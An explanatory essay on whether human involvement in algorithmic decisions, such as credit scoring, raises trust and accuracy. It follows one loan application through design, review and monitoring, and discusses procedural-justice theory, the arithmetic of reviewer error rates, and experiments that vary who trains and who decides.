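# Does a human in the loop restore trust in algorithmic decisions, and at which stage does oversight matter most?

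## What a human in the loop is and where in the pipeline one can stand

Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use algorithms to score people and often to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or bail. They tend to promise that a human is "in the loop", sometimes because the law requires them to. In its broad sense, the term means a person whose input can change what an automated decision system does, at any stage from its design to an appeal against one of its decisions. These people do very different work, and a single loan application can involve most of them.

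Suppose a self-employed courier applies online for €8,000 to replace her van. Her income is irregular, and it dipped two months ago because a large client paid late. Most of the people who influence the decision finish their work before she submits her application.

### One application from design to monitoring

Someone at the bank had to choose what the system predicts. That choice affects every future applicant, but it is made without seeing any of them. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes how a lender uses data on previous customers to estimate the probability that a new applicant will repay. The bank must define "repay", which could mean no missed payment in the first year or no write-off over the whole term. The quantity that a model predicts is its target variable, and it may be only a stand-in for what matters. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts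 loan default as a fairly robust target, though one that rests on social facts, and warns that more data cannot fix a poor target, because the model only gets better at capturing the flaw. The choice of target also settles whose interest counts. *AI under supervision* (2024), an article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), raises the question of whether a credit decision is good for the individual, the bank or society. A bank that predicts repayment has mostly chosen its own interest.

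The data come next. Each past application needs a label, repaid or defaulted, but only loans the bank made can have one. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) treats this as a missing-data problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lending platform. The platform rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. A column that both groups share can also differ in meaning. For an accepted applicant, the loan amount may be the figure left after the credit department reduced it, while for a rejected applicant it is the full sum requested. A data scientist can correct records, drop a column or look for more cases like the courier's, but cannot see whether the couriers the bank turned away would have repaid.

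The labels used to train hiring models are often people's opinions, whereas lending labels record events, such as whether a borrower repaid. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates, notices that it rarely marks women as suitable, and gathers many more ratings of women. The extra data doesn't help because the ratings themselves were the problem. The people who rate candidates have far more power over the result than a clerk who records repayments.

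Then the bank's data scientists build the model. They pick the input variables, try several kinds of model, compare them on data they have set aside, and keep the one that performs best on some chosen measure. Suresh and Guttag warn that a single model for distinct populations may suit some of them badly, a hazard that bears directly on the courier. A dip in monthly income might be a warning sign for a salaried employee but routine for someone who is self-employed.

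The model's output is a score *s*, the estimated probability of repayment, and the bank approves applications with a score above a cutoff. The cutoff is a human choice too. If the bank earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on a default, lending is profitable on average when *s* × *g* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *l*, or when *s* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of €1,200 and a loss of €4,800, the cutoff is 0.80. The courier scores 0.78, so the bank rejects her application. If somebody in the finance department had assumed that the bank recovers another €1,000 from each defaulter, the loss would be €3,800, the cutoff would be 0.76, and the bank would approve her loan for the van.

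Before launch, testers run the model on past cases that the builders have not used, and check its errors and the gaps between groups. What each team may see varies by firm. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people in and around American lending, many of whom described a firewall between builders and demographic data. Builders get no data on race or ethnicity, which keeps it out of the model. At some firms they are also not allowed to see the results of the discrimination tests, so they are told to change the model but not what is wrong with it. Testers do have demographic data, or estimates inferred from surnames and addresses, but they only advise, and the business side may decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost. Their tests also have the same gap in the labels, since past loans cannot show how rejected applicants would have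 repaid.

At this stage, someone might consider the courier herself for the first time. The refusal is a fully automated decision if it takes effect without a person looking at her case, and a hybrid decision if a loan officer considers the case as well. The officer may override the system, meaning replace its output with a different decision. The officer can call the courier, read her bank statements and find out about the client who paid late, information that is not in the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, holds that oversight at this point can be the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). This argument is about timing, and the officer's view is limited in other ways. The officer cannot tell from one file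 that the model marks down self-employed people in general, and an officer who confirms the refusal will never learn whether it was a mistake.

An appeal lets the courier submit her own evidence, such as the client's late invoice, and whoever handles the appeal can reverse the decision. But appeal handlers see only the people who complain. The EDPS points out that applicants do not always know an algorithm decided about them. Someone who has just received a loan she cannot afford also has little reason to object.

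Months later, a risk or compliance team reviews the results in bulk. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes the task for a bank as observing the sequence of lending decisions and checking whether it meets a chosen standard of fairness between groups. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the monitoring of aggregate behaviour systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A refusal rate that rises slowly among the self-employed may be visible only at this level. The team can have the model retrained or withdrawn, but it sees the courier's application only as one among thousands, and any change comes too late for her first application.

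### In, on and over the loop

People use "human in the loop" to describe many different roles. Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, includes people who provide guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. HIIG counts both the workers who clean training data and the doctors who use an AI system's first assessment of an X-ray. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find three traditions behind the term. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites American nuclear policy, which uses the term in a similar sense. In machine learning, the third tradition, the human supplies feedback that trains the model. A bank that hires people to label past loans could therefore truthfully say it keeps humans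 in the loop, while its customers might assume that an officer approves each application.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human is there while the system learns or while it decides. They accept the image of a loop where a system learns from repeated human feedback, but reject it for deployed systems that decide cases. They trace the image to robot control systems, where information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back, so the person is part of a real circuit. A loan decision has no such return path. The phrase is probably too well established to drop, but naming the stage each time removes most of the confusion. Training time covers everything before the system goes into use, from choosing the target, data and labels to building and testing. Decision time covers the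 bank's decision on an individual case, including any human review before the decision takes effect.

The prepositions mark a different distinction, which is whether the system can proceed without the person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human *in* the loop to a gate and a human *on* the loop to a switch. With an officer in the loop, no answer reaches the courier until the officer acts. With an officer on the loop, the refusal goes out by default, but the officer, watching a dashboard, can stop or change it. Baum and Laux draw the line between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. A human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. At the bank, this might be a committee that sets the cutoff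 and reads a monthly report.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different way that oversight fails at each position. People who approve every case start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who monitor become less vigilant over time, and people over the loop see harm to individuals late.

Writers use "on the loop" and "over the loop" differently. The EU's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, counted intervention during the design cycle as "on the loop". Baum and Laux also extend "on" to people who audit logs afterwards or set limits in advance, whom other writers would place over the loop. In *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, "over" means strategic oversight without detailed control. When two writers disagree about humans on the loop, they may be talking about different people.

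None of these positions guarantees that somebody is exercising judgement. An officer who must click "approve" on every file and does so without reading is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but oversees nothing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for instance), and the intention to do the job properly. The overseer's position in the loop determines only part of the first requirement, the means to intervene.

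### Trainers, reviewers and decision subjects

Three roles recur in the research. A trainer is anyone who shapes the system at training time, whether a data scientist, a labeller, a domain expert or a citizen the designers consult. A reviewer can accept or change the system's output in an individual case, as the loan officer can. The decision subject is the person the organisation decides about, here the courier. Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely describe decision subjects as in the loop, although the outcome matters most to them.

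One person can hold several roles. For example, a monitoring team that orders the model's retraining is in effect training the next version. The roles still need to be distinguished, because writers often cite a study of one group as evidence about another. An experiment on whether loan officers follow a model's advice measures how far reviewers rely on the model. A survey that asks members of the public to read about a refused applicant and rate the bank measures what they think of the procedure, and most of them have not been refused themselves. Both kinds of study are described as research on "trust in AI", but officers could rely heavily on a score that applicants resent.

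### Trust, trustworthiness and fairness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a decision process under uncertainty, and the uncertainty is essential. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a critique of a set of AI guidelines, argues that a distinguishing mark of trust is the willingness to rely on someone without being able, or needing, to check what they do. Researchers measure trust by ratings, such as how far the courier says she trusts the bank's procedure, or by behaviour, such as whether she applies there again when she could go elsewhere.

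Trustworthiness is a property of the decision process. A lending process is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves reliance because its decisions are accurate, it does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage, and it corrects its mistakes. Perceived fairness, like trust, depends on who is judging. It is how fair people think a decision or procedure is, whatever its measured error rates or bias.

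The EU's ethics guidelines call for both substantive and procedural fairness, according to *Building trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The procedure is fair to the courier if the bank applies the same rules to her as to others, lets her explain the dip in her income and gives her a reason for its answer. The outcome is substantively fair if she gets the loan when she would have repaid it, and if the bank does not refuse people like her more often than their repayment record warrants. One kind of fairness does not guarantee the other, since an officer may hear her out and still wrongly refuse her, or rightly approve her without opening the file.

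Human review can also raise trust in a process without making it more trustworthy. Suppose the bank truthfully writes to the courier that a member of its credit team has reviewed her application. The reviewer gets 400 files in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each, and works from a screen with the score, the cutoff and a button marked "confirm". The reviewer confirms them all, so every applicant receives the decision that the model would have produced alone. But the courier believes that someone weighed her case, so she trusts the process more, accepts the refusal and does not appeal. The process is now, if anything, slightly worse, because she never sends the invoice that could have corrected the error.

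Wilson and colleagues call this sort of reassurance humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing, and the EDPS warns of a false sense of security. It works because "we're accustomed to trusting humans", as Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist and vice-president at Amazon Web Services, said in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). He added that not all humans are trustworthy. Conversely, a bank that tests its model carefully, corrects it often and automates every decision may deserve more trust than its applicants will give it.

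An organisation that adds a person to its system therefore has to find out whether that person's involvement leads decision subjects to trust the decision and think it fair, and whether it produces fewer errors or less bias than the system would without that person. Both questions apply to the labeller and the tester as much as to the loan officer and the appeal handler, and a yes to one is not evidence of a yes to the other.

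## Theory: why human involvement might matter at each stage

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews some thirty years of research and finds that people care a great deal about the process behind a decision, even when the outcome goes against them. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that involving a human could make the courier's refusal seem fairer to her. Whether human involvement also makes decisions like this one more accurate depends on whether people correct more of the system's errors than they introduce.

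### Voice, correction and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this line of research in the 1970s by studying how people in a dispute judge the ways of settling it. They distinguished process control from decision control. Tyler's *What is procedural justice?* defines process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. *Organizational Justice* explains that process control is also called voice because it lets people state their concerns in the hope of influencing the outcome.

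*Procedure* reports one of the group's experiments, in which LaTour, Houlden and colleagues gave 256 students in North Carolina and Hamburg the file of an assault case. Ten statements in the file favoured the plaintiff and four favoured the defendant. Most of the students played one of the parties, with five dollars promised to the winner, while law students played the third party who might decide the case. The students compared twelve procedures, ranging from bargaining, where the parties control everything, to an autocratic procedure, where the third party does. Half the students rated how similar the procedures were, and in a statistical analysis of their ratings, third-party control of the decision accounted for most of the differences they perceived. The other half rated each procedure on 15 attributes. The procedures they thought fair tended to give the parties more opportunity to present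 evidence and the third party less control over the decision.

Earlier experiments by the same group found that people's preferences depend on their position in the dispute. Parties with the evidence on their side were more in favor of giving control to the third party, while parties with a weak case wanted to keep it. People who acted as the third party cared more than the disputants about controlling the decision and less about controlling the evidence. If lending is similar, a bank's staff will think of human oversight mainly as the power to override, while an applicant will mainly want someone to listen to her.

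Lea and Walker (1979), in *Efficient Procedure*, place all procedures on a line from bargaining to autocratic decision, with mediation and arbitration in between. A fully automated refusal belongs at the autocratic end, because the bank chooses the evidence and makes the decision. It stays there if a loan officer only reads the file and clicks "confirm". An officer who phones the courier to ask about the dip in her income moves the process towards arbitration. So would an online form that let her upload the late invoice and then recalculated her score, with no human involved. On this theory, a reviewer makes the process fairer only by giving the applicant a voice. A person who helps train the model gives her almost none, because she has not applied yet. If the bank consulted self-employed people while designing the model, they could speak for people like her, but she still could not explain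 her own case.

Thibaut and Walker thought that how much voice people should have depends on the kind of conflict. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* summarises their 1978 theory, which separates cognitive conflicts, about what is true, from conflicts of interest. They favoured giving a third party full control over questions of truth, and letting the parties control the evidence in conflicts of interest. A loan application involves both. Whether the courier will repay is a question of fact, and a good model may answer it better than a hearing would. Where to set the cutoff is a conflict of interest, since a high cutoff protects the bank from defaults but also refuses many people who would have repaid. The bank sets that cutoff at training time, when no applicant is present.

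In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of criteria, which Tyler gives as consistency, the suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. Some of these favour an algorithm. A model applies one cutoff to every file, whereas two loan officers may treat two couriers differently. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes the suppression of bias as acting without self-interest. A model has no self-interest or personal ties, although the bank's own interest can enter through the target variable. Ethicality would favour a human if people think it wrong for a machine to judge them.

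Correctability is a stronger argument for some reviewers than for others. *Procedural Justice* (1996), an article on business regulation, takes the term to mean that people can complain about unfairness to an agency or organisation. The courier can complain to an appeal handler, but not to an officer who checks a refusal before it goes out. Leventhal's criteria therefore predict that a route of appeal will raise perceived fairness more than routine review will. They also allow the trainer a larger role in perceived fairness than Thibaut and Walker's theory does, provided that people believe the trainer has removed bias or error from the system.

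Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind offered another explanation of why voice matters. The instrumental view is that people want a say because it may get them a better outcome. Tyler and Lind's relational view, which Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) set beside it, is that people also learn how much they count from the way an authority treats them. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) tested the relational view in two studies, one of which asked American and Japanese students to rate ways of resolving a hypothetical dispute. Voice appeared to make procedures seem fairer by increasing people's trust in the other side's benevolence and their sense that their status was recognised. The evidence consists largely of correlations between ratings, so people could also be crediting an authority with good intentions because they already think its procedure is fair. Tyler and colleagues accept that the instrumental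 view also has support from studies that link approval of a procedure to favourable outcomes and a sense of control over them.

Tyler's later summary in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* keeps both strands. It divides procedural fairness into fair decision making, which covers voice and neutrality, and fair treatment, which covers trust and respect. A reviewer's clearest advantage over both a model and a trainer is in showing respect. The officer can address the courier by name, take her explanation seriously and apologise for the delay, whereas the data scientist who built the model never deals with her. But if the relational view is right, this courtesy will make the process seem fairer even when the officer has no power to change the refusal.

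### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard model of trustworthiness comes from research on organisations. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995 that trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on their beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in the relevant area. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than personal gain. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

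This theory is about trust in someone with motives. A scoring model can be competent, but it does not wish the courier well or keep its word, so her beliefs about benevolence and integrity must be about the bank and the people who work on the system. Human trainers could raise her trust by showing ability or integrity, for instance if she learns that experienced lenders checked the labels or that an outside tester could stop the launch. Benevolence is harder for trainers to show because they do not know her, but a reviewer can show it by considering her circumstances. She may still doubt the reviewer's ability if she thinks an officer is worse than a model at predicting repayment or more likely to be prejudiced.

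In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system. One automates its treatment plans, and the other has doctors who review the plans and can change them. The article gives several reasons why patients might prefer the second hospital. Some concern ability, such as the belief that doctors will prevent errors. Others are closer to benevolence, such as empathy and attention to individual circumstances, or to integrity, such as having someone to hold accountable. People also expect that they can ask a doctor for an explanation or persuade the doctor to change the plan, which restores their voice in the decision. The article adds that even a purely symbolic human can make the process feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does on a phone screen.

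Each of these beliefs can be false. The doctor may understand the diagnosis no better than the patient, or have no authority to change it. The model of ability, benevolence and integrity explains what people take as evidence of trustworthiness, but an organisation can provide that evidence without being trustworthy.

### When review reduces errors

In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. The effect of a reviewer therefore depends on only three quantities. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and reverses, and *f* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

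error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Review breaks even when this equals *e*, the rate without review. The errors it creates, (1 − *e*) × *f*, must then equal the errors it removes, *c* × *e*, which gives

*f* = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If *f* is higher than this, the reviewer adds more errors than they correct. In other words, a reviewer lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to overturn by mistake.

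A reviewer who confirms everything has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, and leaves the error rate at *e*. Suppose instead that a reviewer always imposes their own judgement and is right in a share *a* of all cases. This reviewer is right in a share *c* of the cases the system got wrong and 1 − *f* of the cases it got right. Weighting these shares by the size of each group gives *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*) = *a*, so the error rate after review is 1 − *a*, regardless of the system's answers. If the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, review lowers accuracy to 80%. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, review raises accuracy to 95%, but the organisation then had little reason to buy the system.

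Organisations usually adopt these systems because they expect them to outperform people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that the people whose failings the system was meant to overcome then become its overseers. In-Mind illustrates the problem with a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the diagnosis is a yes or a no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the doctors and the system would disagree in 2,600 of 10,000 cases. The system would be right in 1,800 of those and the doctors in 800, so a doctor who knows only that they disagree should defer to the system.

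Yet the system and the reviewer are both wrong in only 200 cases. Someone who always knew which one to believe could cut the system's errors from 1,000 to 200, so a less accurate reviewer can in principle be very useful. But the reviewer needs a way to tell which disagreements to act on. The most promising basis is information the system lacks, like the late payment the loan officer hears about on the phone.

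### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a system gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors removes 400. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,000 right decisions, that adds 270 errors, leaving 870. If the reviewer overturns 5%, that adds 450, leaving 1,050, which is more than without review. The break-even value of *f*, the share of right decisions overturned, is 4.4%. A difference of two percentage points in *f* can therefore determine whether review reduces errors, and an organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would not notice.

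Suppose a trainer finds a fault in the model before launch, and fixing it removes 300 errors without adding any. The system now makes 700 errors without a reviewer, fewer than the 870 that remained with the better reviewer. If the bank then adds that reviewer, still with *c* = 40% and *f* = 3%, the reviewer corrects 280 errors and introduces 279. Reviewing all 10,000 files therefore reduces the total by one, to 699.

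| | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, *f* = 3% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| Original system, *f* = 5% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Repaired system, no review | 700 | – | – | 700 |
| Repaired system, *f* = 3% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |

This result assumes that the reviewer keeps overriding as readily after the system improves. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person has to pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs from others that resemble them. Both *c* and *f* then depend on how well the person can tell the two apart and how much evidence the person demands before acting. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may only make them demand less evidence, which raises *c* and *f* together. In the textbook version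 of the theory, where the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the reviewer in the example could demand enough evidence to override only 0.8% of right decisions. This reviewer would catch only about 22% of the errors but would still reduce the repaired system's 700 errors to about 622. Review therefore remains useful after the repair, as long as the reviewer knows that the system has improved and intervenes less.

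Overseers would do better at any level of caution if they could tell right outputs from wrong ones more reliably. Gaube and colleagues list things that stop overseers from noticing relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Whoever designs the review can control several of these.

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer catches the same share of every kind of error. Some errors are one-off, such as a mistyped income. Others are systematic, such as marking down self-employed people, which is hard to spot from a single file. Suppose the 300 errors the trainer removes are all systematic, and the reviewer would have caught only 30 of them, along with 370 of the 700 one-off errors. Before the repair, 870 errors remain after review, as in the example. After the repair, with *f* still at 3%, the reviewer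 catches 370 of the remaining 700 errors and creates 279, which leaves 609. Here the bank benefits from having both the trainer and the reviewer because they remove different errors.

An officer who has spent years lending to couriers may instead recognise at once that the model misreads their income. If this officer catches 270 of the 300 systematic errors but only 130 of the one-off ones, the total before the repair is again 870. After the repair, the same review leaves 849 errors, more than the 700 that the system makes alone. An overall catch rate of 40% fits both cases, so a bank that knows only this rate cannot tell whether to keep its reviewers after a repair.

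The formula also treats all errors as equal. In the earlier loan example, the bank lost €4,800 on a default and gave up €1,200 when it refused someone who would have repaid. If the 400 errors the reviewer catches are all loans that would have defaulted, and the 450 new errors at *f* = 5% are all refusals of people who would have repaid, the review saves €1.92 million and costs €540,000. The bank is €1.38 million better off despite making 50 more errors, but 450 people are refused loans they should have received.

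### How a reviewer changes what a fair model does

Besides accepting or reversing an output, real reviewers interpret it in light of what they already believe, which can change the effect of a trainer's choices. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study the common practice of withholding a protected characteristic, such as gender or race, from a model. Their formal model represents the decision-maker's beliefs and preferences, and how the person revises those beliefs after seeing the prediction. When the prediction only assists a person, rather than determining the decision as it does under automation, withholding the characteristic may fail to reduce the disparity between groups and can even increase it.

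Suppose men and women both average 60 on a test, but an assessor believes that men score ten points higher. The trainer of a decision aid has removed gender to prevent bias, so the aid reports only the overall average of 60. A fully automated system would predict 60 for everyone. The assessor accepts 60 as the overall average, applies the supposed difference, and predicts 65 for a man and 55 for a woman. Separate averages for men and women would have contradicted the assessor's belief and could have corrected the bias.

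The three researchers tested the idea on American adults recruited online, with a target of 1,250 participants. Participants assessed the performance of men and women. Some received separate averages for each gender, and others received averages taken across both. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that separate averages would raise the predictions for women relative to those for men. In a talk on the work, Gillis (2025) reported that the experiment confirmed that leaving protected characteristics out of a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. The effect will not occur everywhere, because it depends on what the decision-maker believes and what the data show. If the true averages differed, reporting them separately could widen a gap. But the effect means that a tester who finds a model fair on its own has not yet tested the process that a bank with loan officers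 will use. The American lenders that keep demographic data away from their model builders could therefore get different results from the same precaution, depending on whether a person makes the final decision.

### Predictions for the experiments

The theories of fairness disagree about what a human reviewer has to do. If people want process control, a reviewer who never contacts them should add little, and an automated process that accepts their evidence should do nearly as well as a reviewer who listens. If they want recognition, a human who listens should do better than the machine, even among people who are refused. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) addresses a related question with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary. If people value only error correction, they should lose interest in a reviewer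 once they learn that the reviewer corrects nothing.

Under all the theories, a human who trains the system has less room to raise perceived fairness than one who reviews its decisions, though for different reasons. In an experiment that varies both who trains the system and who decides, the human decision-maker should therefore have the larger effect. Under the model of ability, benevolence and integrity, a human trainer could still have an effect if people learn something about that person's competence or independence, which they can't learn from the words "trained by humans" alone. The model also implies that a reviewer will add less trust in tasks where people think machines are more able than humans and motives matter little.

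Preferences should also differ between applicants. By analogy with Thibaut and Walker's disputants, someone with a spotless credit history may be content to let the model decide, while someone with an irregular income will want to explain it to a person. Surveys that ask people to imagine an average case could miss this difference.

The main prediction about accuracy is that reviewers who are less accurate than the system, and have no information it lacks, will usually make its decisions worse unless they override rarely and selectively. To test this, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the system got right. They also need to measure *c* separately for one-off and systematic errors, because only that comparison shows whether a trainer and a reviewer would correct the same mistakes.

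## Experiments that vary both who trains the system and who decides

Theories of procedural fairness predict that having a human decide a case increases perceived fairness more than having a human train the system. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both roles, so that some participants read about a process with a human in both, some in only one, and some in neither. Few researchers have run such an experiment, and two early attempts, from 2019 and 2020, produced different results. A 2025 experiment, which varied the human role at decision time and design choices at training time, produced a third result.

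### A meal plan or a prison sentence

For *In AI We Trust?* (2019), IBM researchers Ashoori and Weisz asked people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to rate short descriptions of decision processes. Each description combined seven facts, and each fact had two versions. One of the two facts about the human role was whether a person made the final decision with help from an AI model or the model decided alone. The other was whether a team of data scientists had trained the model or software had built it automatically, "without human intervention".

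The other facts set the stakes (a customer's meal plan or a convicted person's prison sentence) and how much people could find out about the model. The model was either interpretable, meaning someone could examine it and see why it reached a decision, or a black box. Three kinds of information were each either available or not: how the model was trained and tested, what it recommended for other people, and how confident it was in its recommendation.

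Seven facts with two versions each give 2⁷ = 128 descriptions. Each participant rated one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence. After excluding 42 people who got too many attention questions wrong, Ashoori and Weisz had 320 participants and 640 ratings, five for each description. Participants used a four-point scale to agree or disagree with statements about whether the process was trustworthy, reliable and technically competent. Other statements covered how much they liked the process and felt confident in it, which the researchers call personal attachment.

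The table gives the results for trustworthiness. The last column is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other effects. The researchers follow the convention that 1% is a small effect, 6% is medium and 14% is large.

| Fact varied | Mean ratings, out of 4 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing information: available / not available | 2.4 / 2.0 | 10% |
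| Stakes: meal plan / prison sentence | 2.4 / 2.0 | 8% |
| Model: interpretable / black box | 2.4 / 2.1 | 7% |
| Trainer: data scientists / automated | 2.3 / 2.1 | 2% |
| Recommendations for others: available / not available | 2.3 / 2.2 | 1% |
| Decider: human with AI / AI alone | 2.3 / 2.2 | under 1%, not significant |
| Model's confidence: available / not available | 2.3 / 2.2 | under 1%, not significant |

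Contrary to the theories' predictions, the trainer mattered slightly more than the decider for trustworthiness, and clearly more for technical competence, where a human trainer raised the average from 2.3 to 2.6 and a human decider made no significant difference. Participants liked the process a little better with a human in either role, but rated it as more reliable when the AI decided alone (2.7 against 2.5). The reliability items measured whether participants expected the process to treat like cases alike, which is Leventhal's criterion of consistency.

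Telling participants that they could find out how the model was trained and tested had more effect than either human role. It raised trustworthiness ratings about twice as much as telling them that data scientists had trained the model. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because one of the four trustworthiness statements is that the decision-maker needs more information about the model's training and testing. But the personal attachment scale has no such statement, and the information still raised the average on that scale from 1.9 to 2.4. One participant explained that a human trainer is not reassuring without this information, because the scientists could have trained the AI to do something entirely unfair and nobody would be able to tell.

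### Is a human "somewhere" enough?

When the AI in the experiment decided alone, participants rated the process 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on three of the scales if data scientists had trained the model. When a human decided, who trained the model made no significant difference to ratings of trustworthiness or attachment. Ashoori and Weisz infer that a human in the loop is important "somewhere in the process", at training time or at decision time. If so, an organisation that already has a human in one role gains little trust by adding a human to the other.

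They do not print the average rating for each of the four combinations. But each combination received the same number of ratings, 160, so the averages for trustworthiness can be reconstructed approximately from the published means and test statistics:

| | Data scientists trained the model | Automated training |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides with AI | about 2.3 | about 2.2 |
| AI decides alone | about 2.3 | about 2.0 |

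The pattern fits the conclusion, since the process with no human in it scores lowest and the other three are close together, but it could easily be due to chance. For the two roles to be substitutes rather than simply add up, the effect of the trainer must depend on who decides. This interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and its p-values on the three scales are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

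Ashoori and Weisz also tested all 21 pairs of their seven factors for interactions on four scales, which makes 84 tests. If no factors interacted, about four of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. A standard correction for 21 tests would require a p-value below 0.0024. Three scales agree, which helps a little, but the same people filled in all of them, and someone who likes a process will usually call it trustworthy too, so a chance pattern on one scale would probably show up on the others.

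The claim that a second human adds nothing is also weak because the experiment could have missed a small effect. With 160 ratings per combination, the difference between any two combinations has a margin of error of about 0.15 points. When a human decides, the true effect of a human trainer on trustworthiness could therefore be zero or as large as its average effect across the experiment. On technical competence, Ashoori and Weisz did find that a human trainer added 0.15 points even when a human decided.

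Ranking the two stages requires comparing a human who decides using an automatically trained model with an AI that decides alone after data scientists have trained it. In the reconstruction, these score 2.2 and 2.3, a gap well within the margin of error. An experiment would need about 770 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. Comparing each with the fully automated process would show whether human involvement at that stage helps at all, and comparing each with the process that has humans at both stages would show what the second human adds. Researchers should also make these comparisons separately for each kind of decision. Ashoori and Weisz average over meal plans and prison sentences and analyze only pairs of factors, so their results cannot show whether the "somewhere" pattern holds for both.

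Even if the interaction were firmly established, it would support a narrower conclusion than the word "somewhere" suggests. The human trainer in the experiment is a team of data scientists, and the alternative is a model that no human built. Nearly every bank with a scoring model employs data scientists, so the finding, taken literally, would mean that the bank already has its human and that the loan officer who phones the courier adds no trust. The experiment does not test whether people would feel differently about a model that experienced lenders had checked, or one that self-employed borrowers had helped to design. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists a choice over the training algorithm and control over its outputs as separate remedies for the reluctance of people who use algorithms, but the defendant and the meal customer in the scenarios have neither.

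### Two choice experiments

A much larger British experiment indirectly tests whether a human at one stage can stand in for a human at the other. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Participants chose five times which of two imaginary systems for processing work visas they preferred. The systems differed at random in several ways, including how much of the decision the algorithm made (from 25% to 100%) and who had developed it (the Home Office, a private company or university researchers). Each participant also compared systems for issuing parking permits, but those descriptions did not mention the developer.

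People were more likely to choose a visa system in which humans made 75% of the decision than one in which the algorithm made all of it, and less likely to choose one that a private company had developed. The human share mattered less than the algorithm's accuracy or the cost, and it influenced fairness ratings less than it influenced choices. A 75% human share slightly raised perceived fairness for visas but had no detectable effect for parking permits. Where a parking policy gave officials wide discretion over who deserved a permit, people preferred a human share of only 25%.

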